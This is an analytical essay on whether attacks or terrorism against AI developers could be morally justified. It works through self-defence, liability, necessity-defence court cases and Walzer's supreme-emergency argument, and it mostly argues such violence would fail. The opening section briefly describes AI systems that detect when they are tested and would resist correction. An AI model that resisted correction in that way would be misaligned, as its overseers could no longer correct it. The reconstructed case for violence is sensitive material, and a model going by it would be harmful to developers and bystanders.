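# Violence and terrorism to prevent an AI catastrophe: whether they could be justified, and why they would probably backfire

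## The question and the argument for violence in five premises

Some researchers and campaigners believe that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could kill everyone on Earth. A danger that could do this, or could permanently ruin humanity's future, is called an existential threat. The organised campaigns against the threat from AI press for laws and treaties. A few individuals have concluded that the threat entitles them to attack the people who build AI, and some critics of the campaigns think this conclusion follows from the belief, even if those who hold the belief reject the conclusion. This raises the moral question of whether such violence could ever be justified and the practical question of whether it would make the catastrophe less likely.

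The fear is of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. Engineers make a modern AI system by writing a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system does well at the tasks they set, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what the system will aim at in a new situation. Such systems already do things their makers never intended, and some can detect when they are being tested. A superintelligence whose aims differed from human welfare would have reason to resist correction, since correction would keep it from achieving them, and humans might die simply because they were in the way.

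Two further claims explain why an engineering problem could lead to extinction. Engineers usually learn from failure, as when a bridge collapse leads to better bridges, but there may be no next attempt if the first serious failure involves an AI system that can outmanoeuvre everyone who tries to switch it off. AI can also help to design better AI, so the step from a manageable system to an unmanageable one could be short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to press this case, thinks extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though signatories need not share Yudkowsky's confidence.

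Others reject the argument. A reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib (2016) argued that AI not being "automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is. The reply accepted that some AI might well be dangerous, but mainly because governments would build hostile systems on purpose, and described this as no more frightening than the hostile governments that already exist. Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from the harm AI does now and gives companies an excuse to avoid regulation.

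Since 2025, people have attacked or threatened AI executives and the local officials who decide on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at an executive's home. Gunfire hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor the same month, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against other local officials.

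### What counts as violence, and what counts as terrorism

Political violence is physical harm to people, or the threat of it, used for a political end. Sabotage is deliberate damage to property for a political end, with no intent to injure anyone. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. Lawful force is force that a state uses or threatens under public rules that people can know and obey.

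Terrorism is harder to define. In *Terrorism and Innocence*, Coady (2004) cites an estimate of well over 100 definitions in the scholarly literature and partly blames polemic, since people tend to reserve the word for violence they dislike. In *The definition of terrorism*, Miller and Feltes sort the serious academic definitions into two camps, one of which includes the killing of innocent people in the concept. The philosopher Igor Primoratz, who belongs to that camp, defines terrorism in *What is terrorism* as the deliberate use or threat of violence against innocent people to frighten them, or others, into doing something they would not otherwise choose to do.

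The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007) calls definitions of this kind "narrow" and those that don't require the victims to be innocent "wide". Historians mostly prefer a wide definition, because a narrow one excludes most of the nineteenth-century revolutionaries who assassinated officials and called themselves terrorists. Philosophers have a reason to prefer a narrow one, because bombing the senior officials of an oppressive government raises different moral questions from bombing the customers of a tea shop. A narrow definition creates only a presumption that terrorism is wrong, although some philosophers object that it makes terrorism wrong by definition. Violence against innocent people is wrong unless something very weighty outweighs that, and whether anything ever does remains open. In the narrow sense, which is more useful for moral argument, terrorism is violence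 or threats against innocent people, meant to frighten others into a political course.

### Five cases

In October 2024 the campaign group Stop AI announced a sit-in at the office of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its members planned to block the entrance peacefully, accept arrest, come back after their release, and argue in court that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. This is civil disobedience, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats Stop AI and the similar group PauseAI as expressions of public concern, not extremism. Such campaigning counts as terrorism only under an unusual definition, such as Robert Goodin's, which is deliberately frightening people for political advantage. Under that definition a warning alone can be terrorism, and a campaigner who described human extinction to win votes for a ban might qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy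 finds Goodin's definition arbitrary, and it does leave out the violence that most people associate with the word.

A hunger strike usually breaks no law, so it is not civil disobedience unless the strikers trespass. But if political violence were defined as physical harm to a person for a political end, the term would cover hunger strikers as well as assassins, even though the strikers choose to harm themselves. The definition therefore has to specify harm to other people.

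Someone who damages a building after making sure that it is empty commits sabotage. Whether this is also terrorism depends on the definition. Coady's definition includes attacks on the property of non-combatants, while Primoratz's mentions only people. American law is also divided. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title limits domestic terrorism to crimes that involve "acts dangerous to human life", which damage to an empty building may not be. A separate definition for homeland security, in a compilation by the Congressional Research Service, adds acts "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure or key resources", and officials could perhaps apply this to a large data centre. The moral label depends on what the saboteur intended. This is uncomfortable, because good intentions do not protect a cleaner whom the saboteur failed to notice, and reckless damage to a building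 comes close to violence against whoever might be inside.

If governments agree by treaty to limit AI development, one of them might shut down a data centre that breaks the limits, by court order or, as a last resort, by armed force (Yudkowsky's own proposal goes as far as an airstrike). This is lawful force if the rules were public and the owner could have obeyed them. Force is not lawful merely because a state uses it. Coady insists that states can commit terrorism too, and a standard example is the Allied bombing of German cities to terrorise civilians. Lawfulness also does not settle whether an act is right. Coady points out that Germans who took up arms against Hitler would have broken German law but would arguably have been justified. The forum post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces a statement in which Yudkowsky similarly concedes that the distinction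 between lawful and unlawful force, though real and important, does not always match the distinction between right and wrong.

The firebomb at an executive's home is the hardest of the five to classify. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a 20-year-old travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company and threw a firebomb at the executive's residence. The defendant is presumed innocent. The federal charges concern property and an unregistered firearm, but an attempt to kill for a political end is political violence regardless of the charges. Prosecutors said they would treat the act as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim of changing public policy or coercing officials. This test depends on the attacker's motive and not on the victim's innocence, which the statute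 does not mention either.

### Whether an executive is innocent

Under the narrow definition, by contrast, almost everything depends on who counts as innocent. In the technical sense used here, people are innocent if they have not lost their immunity from serious violence by being directly involved in, or heavily responsible for, a grave wrong. Philosophers disagree about who gets to decide what counts as such a wrong.

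Coady wants an objective standard, under which people keep their immunity from attack unless they really are carrying out a harm of the kind that permits a violent response. On this view, if advanced AI is safe, or if building it is a reasonable risk, an AI executive is innocent, and an attack meant to frighten other executives is terrorism, however sincere the attacker. Primoratz's definition takes the attacker's grievance into account, so a person responsible for an injustice that is merely alleged is not innocent in the relevant sense. King Umberto I of Italy made a similar point when he remarked, after surviving an attempt on his life, that the risk came with the job. By this reasoning, killing an AI executive would be political assassination rather than terrorism. That classification doesn't justify the killing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can still condemn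 an assassin for misjudging the policy at issue, or for failing to oppose it by nonviolent means.

Primoratz's concession applies only if the attacker holds a credible view of responsibility, on which people answer for outcomes that their free and informed choices substantially helped to bring about. Émile Henry, a French anarchist who bombed a café in the 1890s, failed this test because he held that everyone content with the existing order was an accomplice, including people who merely lived on dividends. A chief executive who decides to train a more powerful system has a strong connection to whatever that system does. A receptionist at the company or a customer who pays a monthly subscription has almost none. Investors are somewhere in between, and prosecutors allege that the document the San Francisco defendant carried called for crimes against them too.

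An attack on an executive's home also endangers family and neighbours, who are innocent on any plausible account. The philosopher Georg Meggle counts reckless or negligent harm to innocent people, as well as deliberate harm, as terrorism in a strong sense. A firebomb that injured a child in the house would therefore qualify even if the executive had lost all moral protection from attack. Because the word "terrorism" depends on who is harmed and whether they are innocent, "political violence" is the better name for attacks on executives, since it describes what the attacker did without assuming that the victim was innocent.

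### The argument

Critics often state the case for violence on behalf of people who reject it. The Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology*, an opinion piece, reasons that a consistent utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce) must accept more extreme responses as the possible harm grows, at least once petitions and advocacy have failed. The same piece acknowledges that the prominent figures it criticises have condemned the violence. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

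1. Advanced AI threatens catastrophe.
2. The people whom the attack would harm have lost their protection against such harm, or the stakes override it.
3. A private person may act on their own judgement of this.
4. The attack would reduce the danger.
5. No less harmful course would do as well.

If all five are true of some attack, its defender concludes, that attack is justified.

The second premise contains two justifications. The first is that the victims are liable, and so not innocent. A person is liable if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed in order to stop a threat. The second is that even if the victims are innocent, the stakes are high enough to override their rights. A defender of violence needs only one of these to succeed, but liability requires evidence of what each victim has done, while the appeal to the stakes requires evidence of how bad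 and how near the catastrophe is. The appeal to the stakes would also apply to a bystander as easily as to an executive.

The third premise is easy to overlook because people who feel sure of a danger tend to assume they have a right to act on it. Fishback argues in *Great Expectations* that ordinary people give up much of their claim to use violence in defence of themselves or others when they can reasonably expect security professionals to protect them. A defender of violence will answer that no police force protects anyone from superintelligence. Whether that answer works depends on what a state owes people who disagree with it about a danger.

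The fourth premise corresponds to what ethicists call the success condition, which requires that a defensive act have a reasonable chance of averting the threat. The fifth is the requirement of necessity. People who don't believe in absolute rights can insist on both conditions too. Nicholas Fotion judges terrorism by its consequences, and he still demands proof that the end is good enough, that terrorism will achieve it, and that no less harmful means could. Coady similarly argues that a real grievance justifies revolutionary violence only if the violence is better than the nonviolent alternatives and likely to do more good than harm. So a person who thinks that preventing extinction outweighs every right still has to show that the attack would work and that no less violent means would.

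Premise 1 is granted from here on for the sake of argument. This gives the case for violence its best chance, since anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to consider attacking anybody. It also separates whether AI is dangerous from whether violence is justified, two questions that partisans often conflate. Even if believing in a catastrophe did imply that violence was right, that would not be evidence against the belief, because the danger depends on how AI works and what people do with it.

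The argument fails if any one of the other four premises is false. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 24 per cent confident that all four are true. The premises must also all be true of the same act. In an attack on a single executive, the victim is most plausibly liable, but the company can appoint a replacement. A campaign broad enough to slow the whole industry might be more likely to reduce the danger, but it would injure guards, junior engineers and passers-by who have done nothing to make themselves liable.

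## Whether the people who build AI could be harmed in self-defence

Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that you may kill a person who is trying to kill you if nothing less will stop them. The argument for violence extends this permission to attacks on people who build a dangerous technology. Ethicists usually attach four conditions to the permission. Three of them (liability, necessity and the success condition) already appear in the argument's premises. The fourth, proportionality, requires that the harm done not be excessive compared with the harm averted. Many accounts, and much of criminal law, also require imminence, meaning that the threatened harm is about to happen.

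Harming a person who is not liable can sometimes be permissible, but it needs a different justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of an engineer who can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, so the engineer may divert the trolley only if doing so achieves much more good than harm, and many people think the workman is due compensation. Whether preventing extinction could outweigh the rights of innocent people in this way is a question about what Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, a danger so grave and close that it may override the ban on attacking them. The claim that a target is liable is stronger, because it implies that the target has no right that needs to be outweighed.

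### Two accounts of liability

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, describes three people who will kill you unless you kill them. The first is a driver who hates you and is trying to run you over, and you can stop him only by blowing up his truck. The second is a driver doing the same thing because a villain injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. The third has been pushed off a cliff by a villain and will crush you unless you shift an awning, which will deflect him to his death. Thomson thinks you may save yourself in every case, even when the other person is not at fault, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed and therefore lacks a right that you not kill him. A bystander, who has no causal part in the danger, keeps that right, so you may not turn a trolley onto a bystander to save yourself. Thomson also thinks that a third party may generally do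 for you whatever you may do for yourself, which matters here because a would-be attacker claims to be defending everyone.

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, denies that the falling man is liable, because he is not acting and can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. On McMahan's account, liability depends on whether a person is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through action that lacks objective justification. His main example is a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but McMahan holds him liable because he chose to drive, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. McMahan thinks it fairer for the driver to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to. A man who is about to press a button on his phone,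 not knowing that a villain has wired it to a bomb, is not liable on this account, because he had no reason to foresee any danger.

A stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Kimberly Ferzan, is that only blameworthy people are liable. On this view the conscientious driver is not liable. Some philosophers count that in the view's favour, but others find it implausible because it seems to forbid the pedestrian from defending herself.

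### The case that developers are liable, and the replies

The best case against AI developers builds on McMahan's driver. If a person can be liable because of a tiny risk that society accepts, someone who knowingly takes a much larger risk with everyone's life, without asking them and partly for profit, should be liable too. Developers can't plead ignorance, as the man with the phone can, because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Intending no harm doesn't help them much either. The driver intended none, and Thomson thinks that intentions have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Even on the strict view, knowingly imposing a grave risk may be reckless enough to deserve blame.

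The fact that an AI system would do the killing is also a weak defence for its developer. McMahan imagines an official who wrote sophistical arguments for the legality of torture. Someone about to be tortured could permissibly harm the official if this would prevent the torture, even though another person would carry it out. An attacker's mother, however, is not liable for having given birth to him, because giving birth does not cause his later acts in the right way. McMahan doesn't try to say exactly which causal connections count, but an executive who orders the training of a dangerous system is surely closer to the official than to the mother.

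This argument treats a risk as if it were already a threat. The pedestrian may blow up the car because it has gone out of control and will kill her, but she may not blow up passing cars just because driving is risky. An AI developer, even a careless one, resembles a driver whose car is still on the road. Even if advanced AI threatens catastrophe, it doesn't follow that this company's next system will cause it. Thomson's explanation is even harder to apply, because it requires that the other person will kill you unless you kill him. This isn't true of an executive if the company would appoint a successor and build the same system.

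A defender of violence can answer that imposing a risk of serious harm is sometimes enough to justify being killed in self-defence. *Self-Defense and Culpability* (McMahan 2005) discusses someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at another person's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. We tend to think the other person may kill him, even though the gun will probably not fire. Thomson leaves open what to say about merely probable harms, but this verdict is hard to resist, and it means that uncertainty alone does not rule out harming developers in self-defence. The defender can add that if a modest chance of one death is enough, a modest chance of everyone's death should be too. The cases still differ, however, because the man with the revolver has no good reason for what he is doing and killing him ends the danger.

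McMahan holds that people whose actions are in fact justified are not liable to be harmed in self-defence, even if those actions endanger others. Some developers argue that a careful company at the frontier makes catastrophe less likely than a careless one would, which others dispute. If the developers are right, their work is justified. Sincerely believing the argument would not be enough on McMahan's account, because he thinks that even an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control lacks objective justification. A developer's liability may therefore depend on facts about the future that neither the developer nor the attacker knows.

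The philosopher Jonathan Quong rejects McMahan's verdict on the driver. He thinks the benefits of prudent driving are large enough to justify the practice, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. Developers would like to say the same of AI. Critics can reply that the public never agreed to the risk, but people do not individually consent to cars or chemical plants either. They accept such risks through laws that they can change, and if the laws on AI are too weak, that is a reason to change them. The lack of consent also counts against the attacker, because most of the people the attack is supposed to protect would ask the attacker to stop. Several philosophers think that you may defend others only if they do not validly refuse. On a lenient version of this requirement, one willing victim is enough, and the attacker can be that victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes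 a stricter version, on which a defender deciding whether the harm is proportionate must not count the benefit to anyone who refuses.

On McMahan's account, someone who attacks a person he wrongly believes to be liable becomes liable himself. McMahan describes a frightened householder who mistakes a murderer's innocent twin for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The twin may kill the householder in self-defence, even though the householder's mistake is reasonable. Someone who attacks an executive in the sincere but false belief that the executive is liable is in the householder's position, and a bodyguard may use force to stop the attack.

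### An executive, a researcher, an office worker and a relative

An executive who foresees the danger and has the power to halt a project is the most plausible candidate for liability. A researcher has less power, but taking orders is not a complete excuse. In a case from the philosopher Helen Frowe, one person makes arrows, another dips them in poison, and a third shoots them at a victim who can defend herself only by killing one of the suppliers. Most people think she may kill one. But the suppliers know what the arrows are for, whereas AI researchers work on many things, including methods of detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour. A researcher whose work actually reduces the danger is justified, and an outsider may be unable to tell which researchers these are.

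McMahan and Cécile Fabre have argued that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed, and the same seems true of the office worker who runs the payroll. But a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a very small contribution can be enough. A villain who wants to drown someone in a bathtub pays 110 helpers to pour in one litre each, and 100 litres are enough to kill. No single helper makes any difference, but it seems that the victim may kill one of them if this is necessary to escape.

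The last clause is crucial for AI. If the victim kills one helper, the other 109 still pour more than enough water, so removing one litre cannot save the victim. The case stipulates that the killing makes escape possible. Attacking one engineer in an industry of thousands would have no comparable effect unless it frightened the others into stopping, as in a related case where shooting any one of five riflemen scares off the rest of a firing squad. An attacker may hope for this, but the attack would then use one person's injury to intimidate the others, and many philosophers think using someone as a means is harder to justify than stopping what that person is doing.

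If each of several thousand engineers is liable to be killed, and proportionality compares the threat with the harm to each of them separately, as Frances Kamm suggests, then there is no limit on how many of them an attacker may kill. Many philosophers find this unacceptable when the people killed are not fully culpable. Some conclude that the badness of the deaths adds up even among liable people, and others that the individuals were not all liable. Saba Bazargan's account of complicity extends liability further, to people who intentionally take part in a shared wrong without affecting the outcome, such as a lookout who sleeps through a bank robbery. An office worker at an AI company differs from the lookout in having joined a lawful business whose wrongness is in dispute.

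The relative at home is a bystander, and none of these accounts makes anyone liable for living with an executive. Thomson thinks you may not blow up a trolley to save your own life if the explosion would also kill a person standing beside the track. Harm to a bystander also counts for more than harm to a threatener in judging whether force is necessary. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan argues that a victim should break a threatener's arm rather than inflict a lesser harm on a bystander. An attack on a house where other people live would therefore need a separate justification for endangering them, however guilty its intended target.

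### A danger that may be years away

The truck in Thomson's meadow will hit you in seconds, while a catastrophe from AI might be years away. Imminence is probably best understood as a sign that defensive force is necessary, since there is usually time to deal with a distant threat in some other way. But a hostage whose captor plans to kill her next week may fight tonight if tonight is her only chance. People who fear superintelligence think they are in a similar position, because they believe nobody could stop such a system once it existed. A delay before the danger arrives therefore doesn't rule out defence, although it leaves time for laws, treaties and technical discoveries, and for developers to change their minds. McMahan asks whether someone who merely intends to kill in the future is already liable to defensive harm, and whether it matters that he is preparing to do it. He leaves both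 questions unanswered, and neither directly covers AI developers, who don't intend to kill anyone.

A defensive option is necessary only if, compared with every less harmful option, the extra harm it risks is justified by the extra harm it averts. The usual rule, that you must use the least harmful means that would work, is too simple because the available means rarely have the same chance of working. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) gives the example of a defender who has a 0.9 chance of survival if he shoots his attacker and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her, which would break her rib. He has to ask whether an extra 0.4 chance of survival justifies killing her. Or suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, and another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units to avert only four more, so it is unnecessary. The units are weighted morally,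 so harm to a bystander counts for more than harm to a liable person. The standard is what a reasonable agent would conclude from the available evidence, even if the defender believes otherwise.

This analysis does not automatically favour opponents of violence. Lazar points out that an increase in the chance of success matters more when more lives are at stake. If an attack would reduce the danger of extinction by more than campaigning, lawsuits or a sit-in would, the difference might justify a good deal of harm to liable people. But the attack has to do better than these alternatives, so the moral argument depends heavily on evidence about what violence achieves. Proportionality depends on this evidence too, because Lazar compares the harm inflicted with the reduction in harm that the defensive act itself brings about. Someone who kills an executive can't count the survival of humanity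 as the benefit if other people would build the same system anyway.

Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs the person it harms. In one example, a gunman has chased his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that the victim has a parachute and can jump to safety. McMahan says that the gunman is not liable to be killed, because killing him is unnecessary. Frowe says that he is liable, because shooting him would be proportionate and avert the threat, although the victim should still jump. Bowen's *Necessity and Liability* sides with McMahan and objects that Frowe's view makes people liable to suffer gratuitous harm. This disagreement matters less for AI if killing an executive would not avert the catastrophe. Frowe holds that force must be a means of averting a threat to count as defensive, even if it is not the least harmful means, so she and McMahan should then agree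 that even a thoroughly blameworthy executive is not liable to be killed for that purpose. Some philosophers think that a culpable person can be liable even to useless harm, but they still regard inflicting it as wrong.

### Whether a hopeless defence can be justified

The success condition sometimes seems to forbid acts that we admire. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the death camp at Treblinka. They knew that they would almost certainly die and could not save the others. The philosopher Daniel Statman noticed that the condition implies they had no right of self-defence to kill those Germans, since doing so would not save anyone (recounted in Hereth 2022, *Honorable Survivors*).

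Statman answers that the fighters had another goal, which was to protect their honour. An aggressor who treats people as mere objects threatens their honour as well as their lives, and resistance protects their honour even when it cannot protect anything else. On this view a hopeless defence succeeds, because resisting is enough to reaffirm the victims' worth. Hereth objects that if victims who do not fight back lose their honour, the theory insults them, and if they keep it, violence was not necessary to protect it. Statman's reply, *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense*, rejects this criticism and maintains that violent resistance is a partial defence because it protects the victim's honour.

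Statman's argument that an attack can be justified as defiance even if it changes nothing is hard to apply to attacks on AI developers, even by someone who expects to die because of AI. A developer who exposes everyone, including the developer's own family, to a risk is not treating people as the Germans treated the Jews of Warsaw, even if ignoring their objections is a kind of disrespect. People who fear AI can also express defiance by campaigning, voting, suing and striking. Bowen argues that anyone who appeals to honour must explain why harming someone affirms it better than a harmless alternative would. He also doubts that honour could justify killing when a person could retreat safely. Frowe thinks that a threat to honour is less serious than the physical threat it accompanies, so it permits less force.

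According to *Against Moral Taint*, a futile defence protects the victim's own honour. This is another reason why honour does not help to justify an attack, because most of humanity has not asked an attacker to defend its honour, and many people would feel dishonoured by the attack. An attacker who appeals to honour has also given up the claim that made the argument for violence urgent, which was that the attack would help to prevent extinction.

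### The necessity defence in court

Criminal law has a similar defence called necessity, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that this prevented something worse, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Federal courts in the western United States require that the defendant chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to avert that harm directly, and had no legal alternative. These elements resemble the moral conditions of proportionality, imminence, success and necessity, although the defence does not require anyone to be morally liable. Courts have traditionally refused to accept necessity as an excuse for murder, the charge for which an attacker would most need it.

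The necessity defence rarely helps protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of protesters who had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, over American spending in El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they object to. It reasoned that a policy adopted by lawful means is not a harm the courts can recognise, that disrupting an office does not end a policy unless officials change it, and that petitioning Congress is always a legal alternative. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but their version of the defence is similar. It requires an emergency, no adequate legal alternative, a reasonable belief that the act was necessary, and an act that creates no greater danger than it avoids.

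State judges sometimes let protesters argue that necessity justified their actions. Local News Matters reported that two defendants did so at the 2026 trial in San Francisco of seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over the war in Gaza. Stop AI planned to use the same defence for two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who were due to stand trial in January 2025 for blockades at OpenAI, on the grounds that the company "is building something that could kill everyone". A member of the defence team later served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Levy (2025) reported another postponement in November 2025, when Reichstadter repeated that he would do whatever it took "nonviolently".

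The first member to stand trial in San Francisco was instead Wynd Kaufmyn, aged 68, over a February 2025 blockade in which protesters chained OpenAI's front door shut and sat in front of it. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). No necessity defence succeeded in her case, but the jurors may not have considered one, since a judge can keep the defence from them. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn received a jail sentence and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop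 AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, intends to continue organising while she serves it.

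## Whether terrorism is ever permitted, even in a supreme emergency

An attack on the AI industry would probably harm people who are not liable, so anyone defending it has to claim that the stakes override those people's rights. If the attacker also means to frighten others into giving up AI, this is a defence of terrorism in the narrow sense. The philosophers who think such terrorism could ever be right are mostly thinking of wars and oppressed peoples, and an attack over AI would have to meet the conditions they set.

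### Why most moral theories condemn it

Terrorists deliberately violate the rights of people who have done nothing to lose them, and they do so to influence somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fotion argues that this makes an innocent victim worse off than a guilty one. An attacker who blames his victim at least regards him as a person who did wrong, whereas an innocent victim matters to the attacker only because killing a human being causes more terror. Walzer also points out in *Excusing Terror* (The American Prospect, 2001) that a fairly small number of deaths leaves a very large number of people living in fear.

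Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, do not think that killing an innocent person is wrong in itself, but they can still support a strict ban. Stephen Nathanson argues that an absolute rule protecting civilians would reduce killing in armed conflicts more than any other rule. He expects that people allowed to make exceptions in emergencies would make them arbitrarily, and that each exception would encourage more. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker also choose rules by their results, but they favour one that requires people to prevent disasters even when that means breaking other moral rules. The disagreement is largely about how people would use such an exception. If many would wrongly persuade themselves that it applied to their case, Nathanson's rule would save more lives.

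Per Bauhn defends an absolute ban on different grounds. He thinks innocent people have a right that nothing can override not to be the intended victims of a plan to kill. If we refuse to bomb a city and an enemy then massacres our neighbours, only the enemy is responsible for the massacre. This argument applies less well to AI, because Bauhn is discussing deliberate atrocities by other people. AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, so if everyone died there might be no murderer to hold responsible. An absolutist has to say that we must not kill innocent people even to prevent an accident that kills everyone. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, rejects absolutism partly for this kind of reason, and cites Hegel's warning that doing justice should not mean letting the world perish.

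### Defences from good results and from fairness

The most direct defence of terrorism appeals to its results. Ted Honderich judged political violence by his "principle of humanity", that we should take rational steps to get people out of bad lives and keep them out. In *After the Terror* he concluded that Palestinians had a moral right to their terrorism against Israel. Critics object that such a principle gives too little weight to the innocence of the people killed. But even Honderich's principle does not justify terrorism that fails, since steps that cause more misery than they prevent are not rational.

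Kai Nielsen, a socialist and consequentialist, was more specific about when terrorism works. He thought it had been useful in Algeria and South Vietnam, where it accompanied guerrilla warfare in a long war of liberation, but that small-scale terrorism used alone to provoke the masses into revolt was ineffective and often counterproductive. Someone who attacks an AI company has no guerrilla army to support and no mass uprising to join, so the attack resembles the terrorism Nielsen rejected. Neither philosopher's view gives much support to an attacker who cannot show that the attack would work.

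Virginia Held argues in *How Terrorism Is Wrong* (2008) that justice can sometimes permit terrorism. Suppose a society respects the human rights of one group and violates those of another, and only a limited use of terrorism can lead to a society that respects everyone's rights. Some people's rights will be violated during the transition whatever happens. Held thinks it is fairer for the privileged group to suffer some of these violations than for the oppressed group to go on suffering them all. On her view, terrorism against members of the privileged group is then justified, provided the rights at stake on each side are equally important.

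Primoratz objects that this treats people as interchangeable parts of a group. A privileged person who dies in a bombing loses everything, and spreading the violations more evenly does not make up for her loss. Held replies that the members of the oppressed group are individuals too, and that leaving the distribution as it is ignores their claim to fairness.

Even if Held is right, her argument does not apply to extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI executives and their children too, so there is no protected group with whom the victims could share the burden. It is unfair that developers profit from a risk that other people only bear, as a defender of violence might point out, but attacking innocent people would not spread the risk of extinction more evenly. It would leave everyone exposed to that risk and injure some people as well.

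### Walzer's argument

The best-known defence of an exception comes from Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who had used it in 1939 when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway. Walzer's argument has roughly five premises:

1. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and the justice of a war does not cancel it.
2. Some dangers are so horrifying that permitting them would be worse than violating this right.
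3. The danger is close.
4. Attacking civilians might avert the danger, and nothing else has a reasonable chance of doing so.
5. Political leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold a moral rule, but they may not sacrifice their people to it.

Walzer concludes that if all of these are true, leaders must attack the civilians, but that the attack is still a crime because the victims have kept their rights.

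Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in the summer of 1940, Germany controlled much of Europe and bombers were the only offensive weapon Britain had. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Britain could therefore hit cities but could not reliably hit a particular factory. From late 1940 the crews aimed at city centres, and by 1942 their main targets were working-class housing. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that this could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. According to Walzer, the bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

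Walzer thinks the early raids were justified if Britain would otherwise have been much less likely to defeat Germany. He admits he has no clear idea what the probabilities were, and describes the decision as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He thinks the emergency ended in the summer of 1942, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates its end to early 1943. Churchill himself said in July 1942 that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids continued until 1945, and most of the Germans they killed died after the emergency had ended.

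Supporters of the later bombing argued that it would shorten the war and save more lives than it took. Walzer says that this would not justify it even if it were true. He takes the same view of Hiroshima. Japan had already lost the war by then, and the bomb was used to obtain an unconditional surrender sooner. The exception therefore covers only preventing something like a Nazi victory, and someone can accept it without accepting that killing innocent people is right whenever it saves a larger number.

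Some critics find it incoherent to call an act both a crime and a duty. Brian Orend prefers to say that bombing civilians is always wrong but that a nation in mortal danger may have an excuse, like a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz answers that governments don't decide this way. Churchill's committees debated the bombing at length, and a minister who panicked would have had to leave. The same answer applies to anyone who spends weeks planning an attack over AI, because fear may explain the plan, but a person with that much time to think cannot claim to have acted on instinct.

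### Whether the exception favours states

Walzer is much stricter with rebels than with governments. He argued that terrorism against a democracy is unnecessary, because people there can pursue their grievances peacefully, and that terrorism against a totalitarian state is bound to fail. Yet the one campaign he justifies, the bombing of Germany, was terrorism against a totalitarian state. Coady (2004), in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, asks why states should have an exemption that other groups lack. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, adds that Walzer makes allowances for statesmen who must act under uncertainty, but for no one else.

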